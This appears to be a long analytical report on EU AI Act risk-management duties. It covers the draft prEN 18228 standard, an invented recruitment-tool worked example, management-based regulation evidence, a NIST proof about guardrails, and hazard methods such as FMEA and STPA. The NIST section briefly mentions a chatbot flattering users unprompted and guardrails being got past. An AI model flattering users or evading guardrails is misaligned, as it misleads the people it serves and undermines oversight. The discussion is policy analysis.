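The standard meant for Article 9 is still a draft. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released it for comment as prEN 18228 in May 2026, and a sample of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is public. The draft follows "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". Unlike ISO 31000, it concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, and CEN-CENELEC state that it is not meant for managing risks to organisations.

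The draft divides the path to an injury into hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm, as product safety engineers have long done. In a power tool, the hazard might be a blade. The risk scenario is that the guard comes loose and someone reaches in, the hazardous situation is a hand next to the moving blade, and the harm is the cut. This division is useful because a team can intervene at each stage. It also requires the team to write down how harm would come about, which is harder than just writing "bias" in a risk register.

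The draft also makes top management responsible for a policy on how the company sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and a separate clause covers the competence of the people who do the work. That clause is directly relevant to whether a team will notice an ethical hazard, since engineers may be fully competent to test a model and still know little about employment discrimination.

In keeping with Article 9, the draft ranks safer design above added risk controls, and both above instructions. The provider verifies that it has carried out each measure, evaluates the residual risk, and checks that it has dealt with every risk it found. It then evaluates the overall residual risk against criteria that it sets through a separate process. Several small risks that are tolerable individually can together make a system too risky to release.

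CEN-CENELEC's draft standard requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is sensible because a single risk threshold could hardly suit an exam-marking system, a surgical robot and a border control system. But it leaves the most contentious decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company that wants to sell the product.

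### A worked example: screening job applications

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications. Recruiters invite people with high scores to interview and usually reject the rest. The company trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions. All the figures that follow are invented.

During development, a team member points out that employers in the past seldom hired people with career gaps. The hazard is the training data, which reflects those decisions. In the risk scenario, the tool learns to mark down applicants with gaps, and a busy recruiter trusts the score. The hazardous situation arises when a well-qualified woman who spent three years looking after her children applies to an employer that uses the tool. The harm is that she loses an interview that an equally qualified applicant without a gap would have got.

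Before testing, the company sets its criteria. It rates severity from 1 to 5 and rates losing a fair chance at one job as a 3, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. For harms of severity 3, it will accept a probability of at most 2%.

In the test, the tool gave low scores to 10% of qualified applicants without a career gap and 22% of those with one. So for 12% of qualified applicants with a gap, the gap explains the low score. Recruiters notice and reverse a quarter of these mistakes, so the probability of harm to a qualified applicant with a gap is 12% × 75%, or 9%. If an employer receives applications from 1,000 qualified people with career gaps each year, 90 of those people lose an interview because of the gap.

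That is well over the limit, so the company starts with the design. It removes the career gap from the data and retrains the tool. The difference shrinks only to 4 percentage points, because the tool can still infer a gap from other details, such as qualification dates. As a further control, the tool prompts recruiters to reread low-scoring applications that contain a gap, and recruiters reverse 60% of the mistakes.

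| Version of the tool | Low scores due to the gap | Share that recruiters let stand | Probability of harm | People affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first built | 12% | 75% | 9% | 90 |
| After retraining | 4% | 75% | 3% | 30 |
| With a second reading | 4% | 40% | 1.6% | 16 |

The company also uses its instructions to explain the remaining difference, but it doesn't assume that anyone will read them. The residual risk is 1.6%, below the 2% limit, and a manager accepts it.

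The company must also decide whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, using a criterion it sets separately from the limit on each risk. Suppose the tool also misjudges foreign qualifications, with a residual risk of 1.5%, and applications in an unusual layout, with a residual risk of 1.8%. Each figure is within the limit, but a qualified applicant with all three features faces a combined risk of about 4.8% if the three are independent. Such an applicant is quite likely to be an immigrant who has raised children.

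The method has turned a vague worry into a measurement, led to a better tool, and spared 74 people a year at a single employer, but its severity score is open to dispute. The company rated the harm a 3 because the applicant could apply elsewhere. A specialist in equality law might rate sex discrimination a 5 and accept a probability of no more than 0.1%, which would make the finished tool's risk sixteen times too high. Both could describe their criteria as objective, and further testing of the tool would not show which of them was right.

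The reason for choosing a 3 also weakens as more employers buy the tool. If twenty employers in the same trade use it, the software is likely to mark the woman down again for the same reason when she applies elsewhere, and she may then be shut out of her occupation. The probability of a wrongful rejection at each employer is still 1.6% on average, so a risk register that records one application at a time would not show this greater harm.

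A score for individual harm also does not measure equal treatment well, because equal treatment is a relation between people. The company could remove the difference by making the tool give low scores to more of the qualified applicants who have no gap. The risk as measured in the table would then drop to zero, although no applicant with a gap would be better off.

Some gaps come from illness. To find out whether the tool disadvantages disabled people, the company needs health data, which EU law protects strictly. Under the 2026 amendment, providers may use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and they must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. A company that finds these conditions too troublesome might test only for sex bias, and its records would then contain a precise figure for sex bias but nothing about disability.

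The calculation also started only after somebody on the team had thought of career gaps. If nobody had, the company could still have carried out every later step correctly for the hazards it had identified.

### Whether product-safety methods suit fundamental rights

The case for using these methods is largely practical. Before the Act, a company could state a commitment to fairness and do nothing more. Article 9 requires it to identify the ways its system could be unfair, measure them, and try to redesign the system before relying on a warning. An inspector can check whether it did so. Many violations of rights by AI systems can also be counted, like the wrongful rejections in the example, and they should be counted even though a right is involved.

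The first argument against treating AI risks like product safety risks is that the harms are harder to compare. Product safety deals mainly with injury and damage, and people broadly agree that a severed finger is worse than a cut, but they don't agree on how an unfair rejection compares with an invasion of privacy. Makers of machines can also use long experience of accidents to decide what risks are tolerable, while a recruitment tool leaves little evidence of whom it wronged.

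A deeper objection is that rights law usually applies a different test. Under EU equality law, a neutral-looking practice that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A court would ask the employer why it needed a tool that marks down career gaps and whether a fairer one was available, and the employer could not answer by showing that the probability had been kept under 2%. The company in the example could therefore record its residual risk as acceptable while its customers were breaking the law.

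Defenders of the product-safety approach can reply that the fault is in the company's criteria, not in the method. A provider can decide that a difference between men and women is unacceptable, however improbable, unless the provider can justify the difference. The draft standard has an annex on fundamental rights, part of which covers how to set criteria for interferences with those rights. However, the annex is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers help but imposes no requirements.

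A careful provider can build the legal question into its criteria, but the providers that most need guidance would not think to do so, and to them a score of 3 and a limit of 2% will seem to settle the matter. Scoring is good for comparing versions of a tool and deciding which hazard to tackle first. But a provider that decides a remaining interference with somebody's rights is acceptable needs to justify that decision in words, so that an outsider can dispute it.

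It also matters who writes the standards, because the choice of method can determine in advance which harms count. CEN and CENELEC work through committees of experts, and companies that will have to follow the standards can take part in national standards bodies. Consumers also have some say. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC, a European consumer organisation for standardisation, with contributing to another of the AI standards from the beginning. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

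### The new dates and the late standards

The amending regulation, which changed the timetable, entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

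The new dates apply to both Article 9 and the deployer's fundamental rights assessment. For machinery, the Commission will separately write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. The literacy duty already applies.

The rules also exempt any model of a high-risk system that a provider put on the market before the relevant date, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could sell its recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 and still sell it in 2029 without applying Article 9, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Few AI products stay unchanged for that long, but the exemption gives companies a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make a tool fairer.

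The main official reason for the delay was that the standards were late. prEN 18228 went out for comment only about three months before the duties were due to apply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard for the Act, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first. Its approval vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal.

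EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers, including governance, documentation and control of the AI system's life cycle. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it mainly concerns how an organisation works. A company that follows it can claim the presumption of conformity for the matters it covers. CEN-CENELEC write that the standard "changes everything", but this is an overstatement, because there is still no harmonised standard for meeting Article 9 in full.

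The European Parliament and Council argue that without standards, guidance and national authorities, compliance would have cost much more than expected and the rules might not have worked properly. They have a point about the authorities, since a duty to answer to a regulator means little in a country that has not yet appointed one. Small companies would also have had to guess what evidence an inspector would want, and perhaps redo the work when the standards came out.

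However, the Act never made compliance depend on the standards. In August 2026, a provider could have read Article 9, listed the hazards of its tool, set thresholds and tested the tool, much as the company in the example did. Equality and data protection law still protect people who apply for jobs and loans in the meantime, but those laws mostly help someone who already suspects that something went wrong. Article 9 is meant to make the provider find the problem first.

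The delay also looks harder to justify given what the draft standard contains. The standard will give companies a common procedure, definitions and examples, which will be somewhat useful. But it will not specify how large a disadvantage for women is acceptable in a recruitment tool, so the tool's maker will face that question in December 2027 with about as much help as it had in 2026. A shorter delay, or one that relieved small companies but still required all others to identify and record hazards, would have met most of the official concerns.

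According to A&O Shearman, the Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the readiness of the supporting measures, but the legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and delays in the standards can no longer postpone the law. If prEN 18228 is still unfinished in December 2027, providers will have to comply without it.

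## Why guidance might work or fail: theory and evidence from older industries

The EU's AI Act and the voluntary frameworks are based on the assumption that companies will find and fix more problems if an outsider tells them to look. The AI Act's main duties do not apply yet, but US authorities have required food and chemical companies to plan for hazards since the 1990s, and researchers have measured some of the results. Scholars have also explained why insiders miss harms and why telling them to look might achieve little.

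### Why developers miss harms

One reason guidance might fail is timing. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes a principle that David Collingridge set out in the early 1980s: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention programs that detect the sentiment of a text, which developers first built for product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. The developers had no particular reason to think about suicide at the stage when they could most easily have chosen different training data.

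Many AI harms arise from how people use a system. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) found that 30.9% of the cases it analysed from an AI incident database involved irresponsible use, unintended use or overreliance. More than half involved unreliable models, and 15.1% involved both kinds of failure. The database covers only reported incidents, so the true shares may differ. The study also concluded that developers could have prevented some of the failures by applying existing research. The dilemma is therefore weaker for a company that builds the tenth recruitment tool than for the one that built the first. Outside guidance can supply a record of earlier failures. It can't predict a truly new use, but it can require a company to keep monitoring a system after release, or to release it in stages so that changes are still easy to make when problems appear.

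Developers also miss harms they could have foreseen. Boyarskaya and colleagues call these "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They read 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a large AI research conference that in 2020 asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Some authors counted only benefits to companies or governments, or considered harm only in connection with war and mass disaster. Others assumed that only users, never developers, could have bad intentions. Some statements read like sales pitches. A few were better, including one that named the online workers who might lose income if software took over data labelling.

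Boyarskaya and colleagues do not report how common each pattern was. They also studied what researchers wrote down, the second of the four steps, so they may have missed harms that an author noticed but left out.

Still, a team may plausibly overlook people unlike its own members. Developers can more easily picture themselves as users of a product than as musicians ranked by Spotify or academics rated by students on a website the academics never visit. A team of young engineers without children might not think of career gaps when it builds a recruitment tool. Outsiders can supply the missing knowledge. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend involving affected people and experts such as social workers in both the design and the choice of remedies. They have less confidence in checklists, which tend to be too general and may narrow a team's imagination to the harms on the list.

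Incentives can also keep developers from finding or fixing ethical problems. Mittelstadt points out that developers work under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and that those who put the public before the company may suffer serious personal consequences. They may never see the people their system harms. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain that a company might not even look for problems, because searching costs money and the company can't know beforehand whether it will find anything worth fixing. It may therefore miss even changes that would have benefited both itself and the public. An outside body can make the search compulsory, protect staff who report problems, or penalise companies that ignore them. Better information alone will not help if the team already knows about the hazard and wants to release the system anyway.

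### The case for making companies plan

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three kinds of regulation. For a recruitment tool, a technology-based rule would prescribe a method, such as deleting all dates from applications. A performance-based rule would limit the result, for example by capping the difference between the shares of qualified men and women whom the tool wrongly rejects. Management-based regulation requires the company to look for hazards, plan measures against them and monitor the results, but lets it choose the measures. Article 9 of the AI Act is largely management-based.

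Prescribed methods work best when companies resemble one another and their technology is stable. Limits on results work when the regulator can measure the results cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where neither condition holds.

In their food safety example, US meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry plants to identify hazards at every stage of processing. Each plant finds the "critical control points" where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and corrects the process when it exceeds the limit. The plant chooses the limits and the equipment. Inspectors do not have to approve the plant's plan in advance, but they can examine it, read the records and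 take their own samples.

The main argument for this approach is that companies know their own operations better than a regulator does. They may find cheaper or more effective measures than an official would prescribe, and their staff may be more willing to follow rules the company wrote itself. The approach also suits a regulator with few inspectors. AI seems a good candidate because applications such as exam-marking software and surgical robots have little in common, the technology changes within months, and unfair decisions are hard to count.

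However, the argument about knowledge is stronger for technical hazards than for ethical ones. The maker of a recruitment tool knows its error rates better than any inspector, but a charity for carers probably knows more than the maker does about why people leave work and what happens when they try to return. A rule that requires the company to plan, without requiring it to consult anyone, leaves out that knowledge.

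Coglianese and Lazer also call the benefits only potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can get companies to take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. This is difficult for AI because a regulator that can't measure unfairness well enough to set a limit will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Some laws don't even require companies to act on their plans. One in Massachusetts only requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan.

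### How planning can become a formality

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American employers responded to civil rights law with symbolic compliance: they set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, and judges came to accept these as signs of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. The legal scholar Ari Waldman made a similar argument about privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), citing symbols such as privacy officers and impact assessments.

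Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls because its actual work is hard to inspect. The organisation then learns to produce whatever auditors can check, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. Laws that require AI audits, such as New York City's law on hiring software, could have the same effect.

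An impact assessment may still lead a conscientious team to notice a problem, whatever its employer's motives for ordering one. But Edelman, Waldman and Power give good reasons to distrust any study that treats the number of policies, assessments or completed audits as evidence of safer systems.

Mittelstadt argues that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI, partly because even people who sincerely support fairness can reasonably disagree about what it requires. The disagreement appears only when someone has to turn the principle into a design. At the company that makes the recruitment tool, everyone might agree to be fair to carers, but some would equalise the error rates, while others would have a person read every application with a career gap. Agreement on the principle justifies neither choice, and Mittelstadt argues that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.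 Outside guidance that only repeats the principle therefore adds little.

Mittelstadt also warns that companies' ethical commitments can give policymakers a reason not to regulate. This counts against relying on principles, but not against more demanding guidance. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, also compare AI with medicine and propose regulating AI developers as well as their industry. Developers who could lose a licence, as doctors can, would have a personal reason to speak up, though licensing would not settle what fairness requires in a particular case.

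### Two studies of toxic chemicals

Evidence from the chemical industry supports both sides. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) examines laws that 14 US states adopted in the 1990s. These laws required plants to plan how they would prevent pollution, without prescribing a method or a result. Bennear used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants subject to such laws with changes at other plants. The analysis accounted for differences between plants and companies, other regulations, and the environmental preferences of each state's residents.

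Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by 30% more than other plants, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant that funded the work. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. Plants under the laws were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

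However, the plants reported their own releases and only had to report chemicals they used above a certain quantity. Stavins and Miller estimate that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting, though they may still have released the chemical. That would inflate Bennear's result if the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to stay below the threshold.

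King and Lenox found the opposite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the Responsible Care programme. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the programme in 1989, after public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The association's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

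King and Lenox compared members with non-members in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for plant size and type of product, as Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than other companies. They attributed this to opportunism, because a company with a poor record could join to improve its image, adopt the codes only on paper, and rely on outsiders being unable to tell it from a careful member. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

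Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from non-members in ways other than size and product type. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it made companies worse.

| | State planning laws | Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Plants that the law covered | Companies that chose to belong to the association |
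| Who set the targets | Each plant | Each company |
| Who saw the results | The state and the public, through progress reports | The association, through self-assessments |
| Penalty | Legal sanctions for failing to plan | Expulsion in theory, but never in practice |
| Effect on performance | Larger cuts in reported releases | No sign of faster improvement |

Neither scheme required a particular reduction in pollution, so the freedom to set targets does not explain the different results. More likely explanations are legal compulsion, public reporting, and poor performers' inability to use a state law to improve their image. The two studies cannot show how much each mattered. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks, often by third parties, among the features of effective programmes. The association,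 now called the American Chemistry Council, later made external verification a condition of membership.

Coglianese and Nash describe other schemes with mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer insisted on it reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. In a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, participants made many of their improvements before the programme started. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can help but are too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

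The comparison with AI holds only in part. Bennear, like King and Lenox, measured the third step, whether companies changed what they did, but did not test whether guidance helped anyone notice a hazard. Plants already had to report toxic releases by name and weight, while an AI company may not know that an ethical hazard exists. Using less solvent also saves a plant money, while making a chatbot less flattering may lose a company customers. The 30% figure therefore can't be used to predict how well a planning rule would work against unfair or deceptive AI.

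King and Lenox's warning applies more directly, because opportunism is easiest where outsiders cannot judge performance. An AI system's fairness is even harder for them to judge than a plant's emissions. An AI company may also describe its product to keep it out of the high-risk category, just as some plants kept their chemical use below the reporting threshold.

### What the NIST proof shows

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from, for example, explaining how to make a bomb. According to NIST, the proof supports a move from securing an AI system once to monitoring and updating it continuously.

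Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that prohibits certain prompts. The number of prohibited prompts is infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Vassilev then considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts.
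2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all prohibited prompts and all proofs until it finds a verified case, and outputs that prompt.
3. The search program has a fixed length apart from the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
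4. The search program would then output a prompt that no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for such an *n*, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

The argument adapts work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument proves that no checker can verify every true statement about prohibited prompts.

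NIST and Vassilev conclude more broadly that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This conclusion needs a further step, because the statement in the proof is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt breaks the policy. If a company's whole policy were to block prompts containing the word "bomb", a simple filter could enforce it perfectly and the theorem would still hold. Real policies deal with meaning and intent, and Vassilev also argues that human language offers practically unlimited ways to disguise a harmful request. This is the better reason to expect that somebody will get past the guardrails. Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far too large to test them all.

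Vassilev advises testers to keep searching for prompts that defeat the guardrails, developers to update the guardrails against each new one, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is sensible advice for a technical hazard.

The proof is much less informative about ethical hazards. Vassilev takes the organisation's policy as given, on the grounds that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour. So the proof does not cover whether a policy is fair, whether developers could have foreseen an ethical problem, or whether monitoring would reveal one. A chatbot can flatter its users without an attacker prompting it, and a monitor that checks for policy breaches will not flag the flattery if the policy allows it.

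Probably no checklist can cover every ethical hazard, because people find new uses for systems and disagree about what counts as harm, but the proof does not establish this either. Continuous monitoring can still help with ethical hazards if a company chooses to track the right things. For a recruitment tool, that would include what happens to rejected applicants, whom neither the company nor its customers have much commercial reason to follow.

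## Methods for finding hazards before an AI system is released

Monitoring reveals a hazard only once a system is in use. Before release, a team has to rely on records of failures elsewhere, analysis of its own design, input from the people the system will affect, and attempts to make it fail. Researchers have tried several of these methods on real AI systems. Nearly all the trials measured the first two steps, noticing and recording hazards. Hardly any followed a hazard through to a design change, and none tested whether anyone was accountable to an outside body for it.

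An invented example shows how the methods differ. A doctors' practice plans to let an AI assistant decide which patients get urgent appointments. Patients describe their symptoms in an online form, and the assistant marks each request urgent or routine. A booking program then offers the patient either one of twelve same-day slots or an appointment within two weeks.

### Lists of known harms

The quickest method is to go through a list of harms that others have compiled and ask whether the new system could cause each one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 such lists for AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository combines many of them into a database of over 1,700 risks. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, it sorts risks by cause and by subject. The causal categories cover whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the act is intentional, and whether it happens before or after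 release. The seven subject domains include discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

At the doctors' practice, the discrimination domain might lead someone to ask whether the assistant serves patients worse when they write in a second language. The category of unintended human acts after release might lead them to ask whether receptionists will stop reading requests marked routine. The list supplies only the categories, so someone who knows the practice has to come up with the specific questions.

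Incident databases record actual failures. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes one of the largest, AIAAIC, which holds more than 2,200 incidents reported in the media. It is hard to tell which of them are relevant to a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool for this from 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. It scores each incident by how similar its description is to the product's and how many of eight features the two share, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. It then shows the product team the five highest-scoring incidents.

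A law could also serve as a list of hazards, but the AI Act is a poor one because most of its requirements for high-risk systems concern processes and documents. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided these rules into 87 requirements and found that only a minority addressed a particular source of AI risk, such as incomplete training data.

Outside guidance can help only if developers use it, and many do not answer even a simple request to describe risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those left the template's request for information unanswered. After removing duplicates, the study had 2,672 cards with risk sections of their own. Companies may do better, since many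 people who upload models have no safety staff or customers.

The developers who did respond wrote mainly about technical limits, safety and bias. Researchers, whose work makes up the MIT repository, wrote more about governance and effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of cases in the AI Incident Database, another public collection. These harms depend on how people behave once they have the system. In the appointment example, patients might learn that the words "chest pain" get them a same-day appointment and tell others.

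### Whether lists find only yesterday's harms

One objection to lists and databases is that they contain only harms somebody has already noticed. Defenders reply that most new incidents are of known types, and some evidence supports this. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025, and all of them fitted a taxonomy of nine categories. Misuse accounted for 61% and unreliable outputs for 27%.

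This is a weak test, because the categories are Huwyler's own and very broad. Almost any chatbot mistake is an "unreliable output", even one nobody had thought of before. Huwyler also suspects that bias appears rarely because companies seldom disclose it. Underreporting affects the databases in general, because they depend heavily on the press, and journalists more easily recognise kinds of failure they have seen before. A patient who waits nine days because an assistant misread a message will probably blame the practice rather than the assistant.

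Tang and colleagues tested their tool on products that appeared after the period its training data covers, and it did almost as well as on earlier ones. But the test measured whether a language model preferred the tool's choice of incidents to a simpler method's, not whether old incidents had predicted the harm the new products later caused. Their data could support a better test, since it includes 346 incidents from an early collection and 1,688 that they added later. Independent coders could try to match each later incident to an earlier one, with "no match" as a permitted answer, and count only matches specific enough to have suggested a test or a design change.

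Until somebody does this, incident data cannot settle the dispute. The defenders are probably right that entirely new kinds of harm are rare, but a team can still miss a known kind in its own product. Discrimination has been on every list of harms for years, yet a team that has read such a list may not realise that its own assistant fails patients who apologise for bothering the doctor.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

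Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the system's parts or steps. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, first on military equipment. The team lists everything the system has to do and asks how each function could fail. For each failure, it writes down the effect, the cause, and any control that might detect it. It then scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how often the cause is likely to occur, and how hard the failure is to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

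Here are two failures the practice might list:

| | Heart attack marked routine | Prescription request marked urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The patient describes the pain in unusual words | The patient writes that the tablets run out today |
| Effect | The patient may die | Someone else waits an extra day |
| Severity | 10 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 6 |
| Detection | 6 | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 120 | 120 |

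By this measure the two are equally important, though hardly any doctor would agree. The scores are ranks, which put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. Multiplying them wrongly treats a death, scored 10, as two and a half times as bad as a day's delay, scored 4. Also, 24 different combinations of scores give 120, and the team can't tell from the number alone which one it is looking at.

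*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an extension of the method that ranks failures by criticality, usually based on severity and probability. If the practice multiplied those two scores, the heart attack would score 20 and rank below the prescription request, at 24. A sounder rule is to examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models suggest useful failures to consider but score them inconsistently, so people need to check the results.

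Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) makes a team go through a process step by step, including the dull steps. Its main weakness is that it considers failures one at a time. One prescription request wrongly booked into a same-day appointment does little harm. But if twelve of them fill the same-day appointments by nine o'clock, the next patient with a serious illness can't get one. An FMEA table misses this combined effect because each row covers a single failure.

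### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents that arise from the way parts work together. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it with John Thomas after software had made accidents harder to explain as a chain of broken parts. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, based on what the people concerned value, and the conditions that could lead to them. The practice might list a patient's death, a breach of privacy, and unequal access to care.
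2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The practice manager sets the rules, the assistant instructs the booking program, and patients' messages provide the feedback.
3. Take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the unsafe instruction might occur, and write a requirement that prevents it.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe:

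| How the instruction is unsafe | The appointment assistant |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A patient with signs of sepsis gets no urgent appointment |
| Given when it causes danger | A patient having a stroke gets a slot at four o'clock and waits for it instead of calling an ambulance |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant marks a request urgent after the last slot has gone |
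| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A patient stays in the routine queue after getting worse |

The stroke is an interesting case because a test of the assistant's accuracy would count "urgent" as the right answer.

The problem in the last row can arise without any part of the system failing. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that she has had a stomach ache since breakfast. The assistant marks her request routine, as a doctor might have done, and she gets an appointment on Friday. On Tuesday night she writes again that the pain has moved to her lower right side and she has a fever, which are typical signs of appendicitis. The booking program has a sensible rule that nobody may hold two appointments, so it attaches her second message to Friday's appointment for the doctor to read then, and the assistant never receives it.

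The form, the assistant and the booking program all worked as designed, yet the woman's appendix may burst on Wednesday. The instruction to treat her as routine was safe on Monday but became unsafe on Tuesday. An analyst using STPA would find this problem because the diagram has no arrow carrying new symptoms back to the assistant. The system must therefore make a new decision whenever a waiting patient sends a new message. An FMEA might have found the same gap, but only if someone had thought to list "reassess waiting patients" as a function even though the system didn't have it.

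STPA does not estimate how likely the hazards it finds are. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis. A team can therefore finish with a long list of hazards and little idea of which to address first.

### Trials on image generators and medical systems

Shalaleh Rismani and various co-authors have done the most sustained work on applying these two methods to machine learning. They began with *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FMEA and STPA to 30 practitioners at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of AI. Most welcomed the structure, but they also noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. Several wanted evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

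In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied both methods to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and an artist's use of the product. They did the analysis themselves after interviewing eight industry experts and holding workshops with 15 artists. Each method took the lead author 10 to 12 hours per stage.

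Across the three stages, FMEA identified 47 possible failures and STPA identified 47 unsafe instructions. The match is a coincidence, and because several of the lists were deliberately incomplete, their content is more informative than the totals, which are little help in judging which method is better. In the data stage, 12 of the 22 failures from FMEA had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words or words that particular social groups use. Since new words often come from marginalised groups, artists from those groups might find that the product didn't recognise their words. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this failure. STPA also identified it, along with organisational problems that FMEA had missed, such as the ethics team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team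 to use them.

The study is decent evidence that methods designed for machinery can lead analysts to ethical hazards. But it had no comparison group that spent the same hours thinking about the product without these methods, and nobody checked which of the predicted failures occurred. Most of its authors worked at Google, where Rismani was an intern, so they knew the industry well but were not a product team with a launch date.

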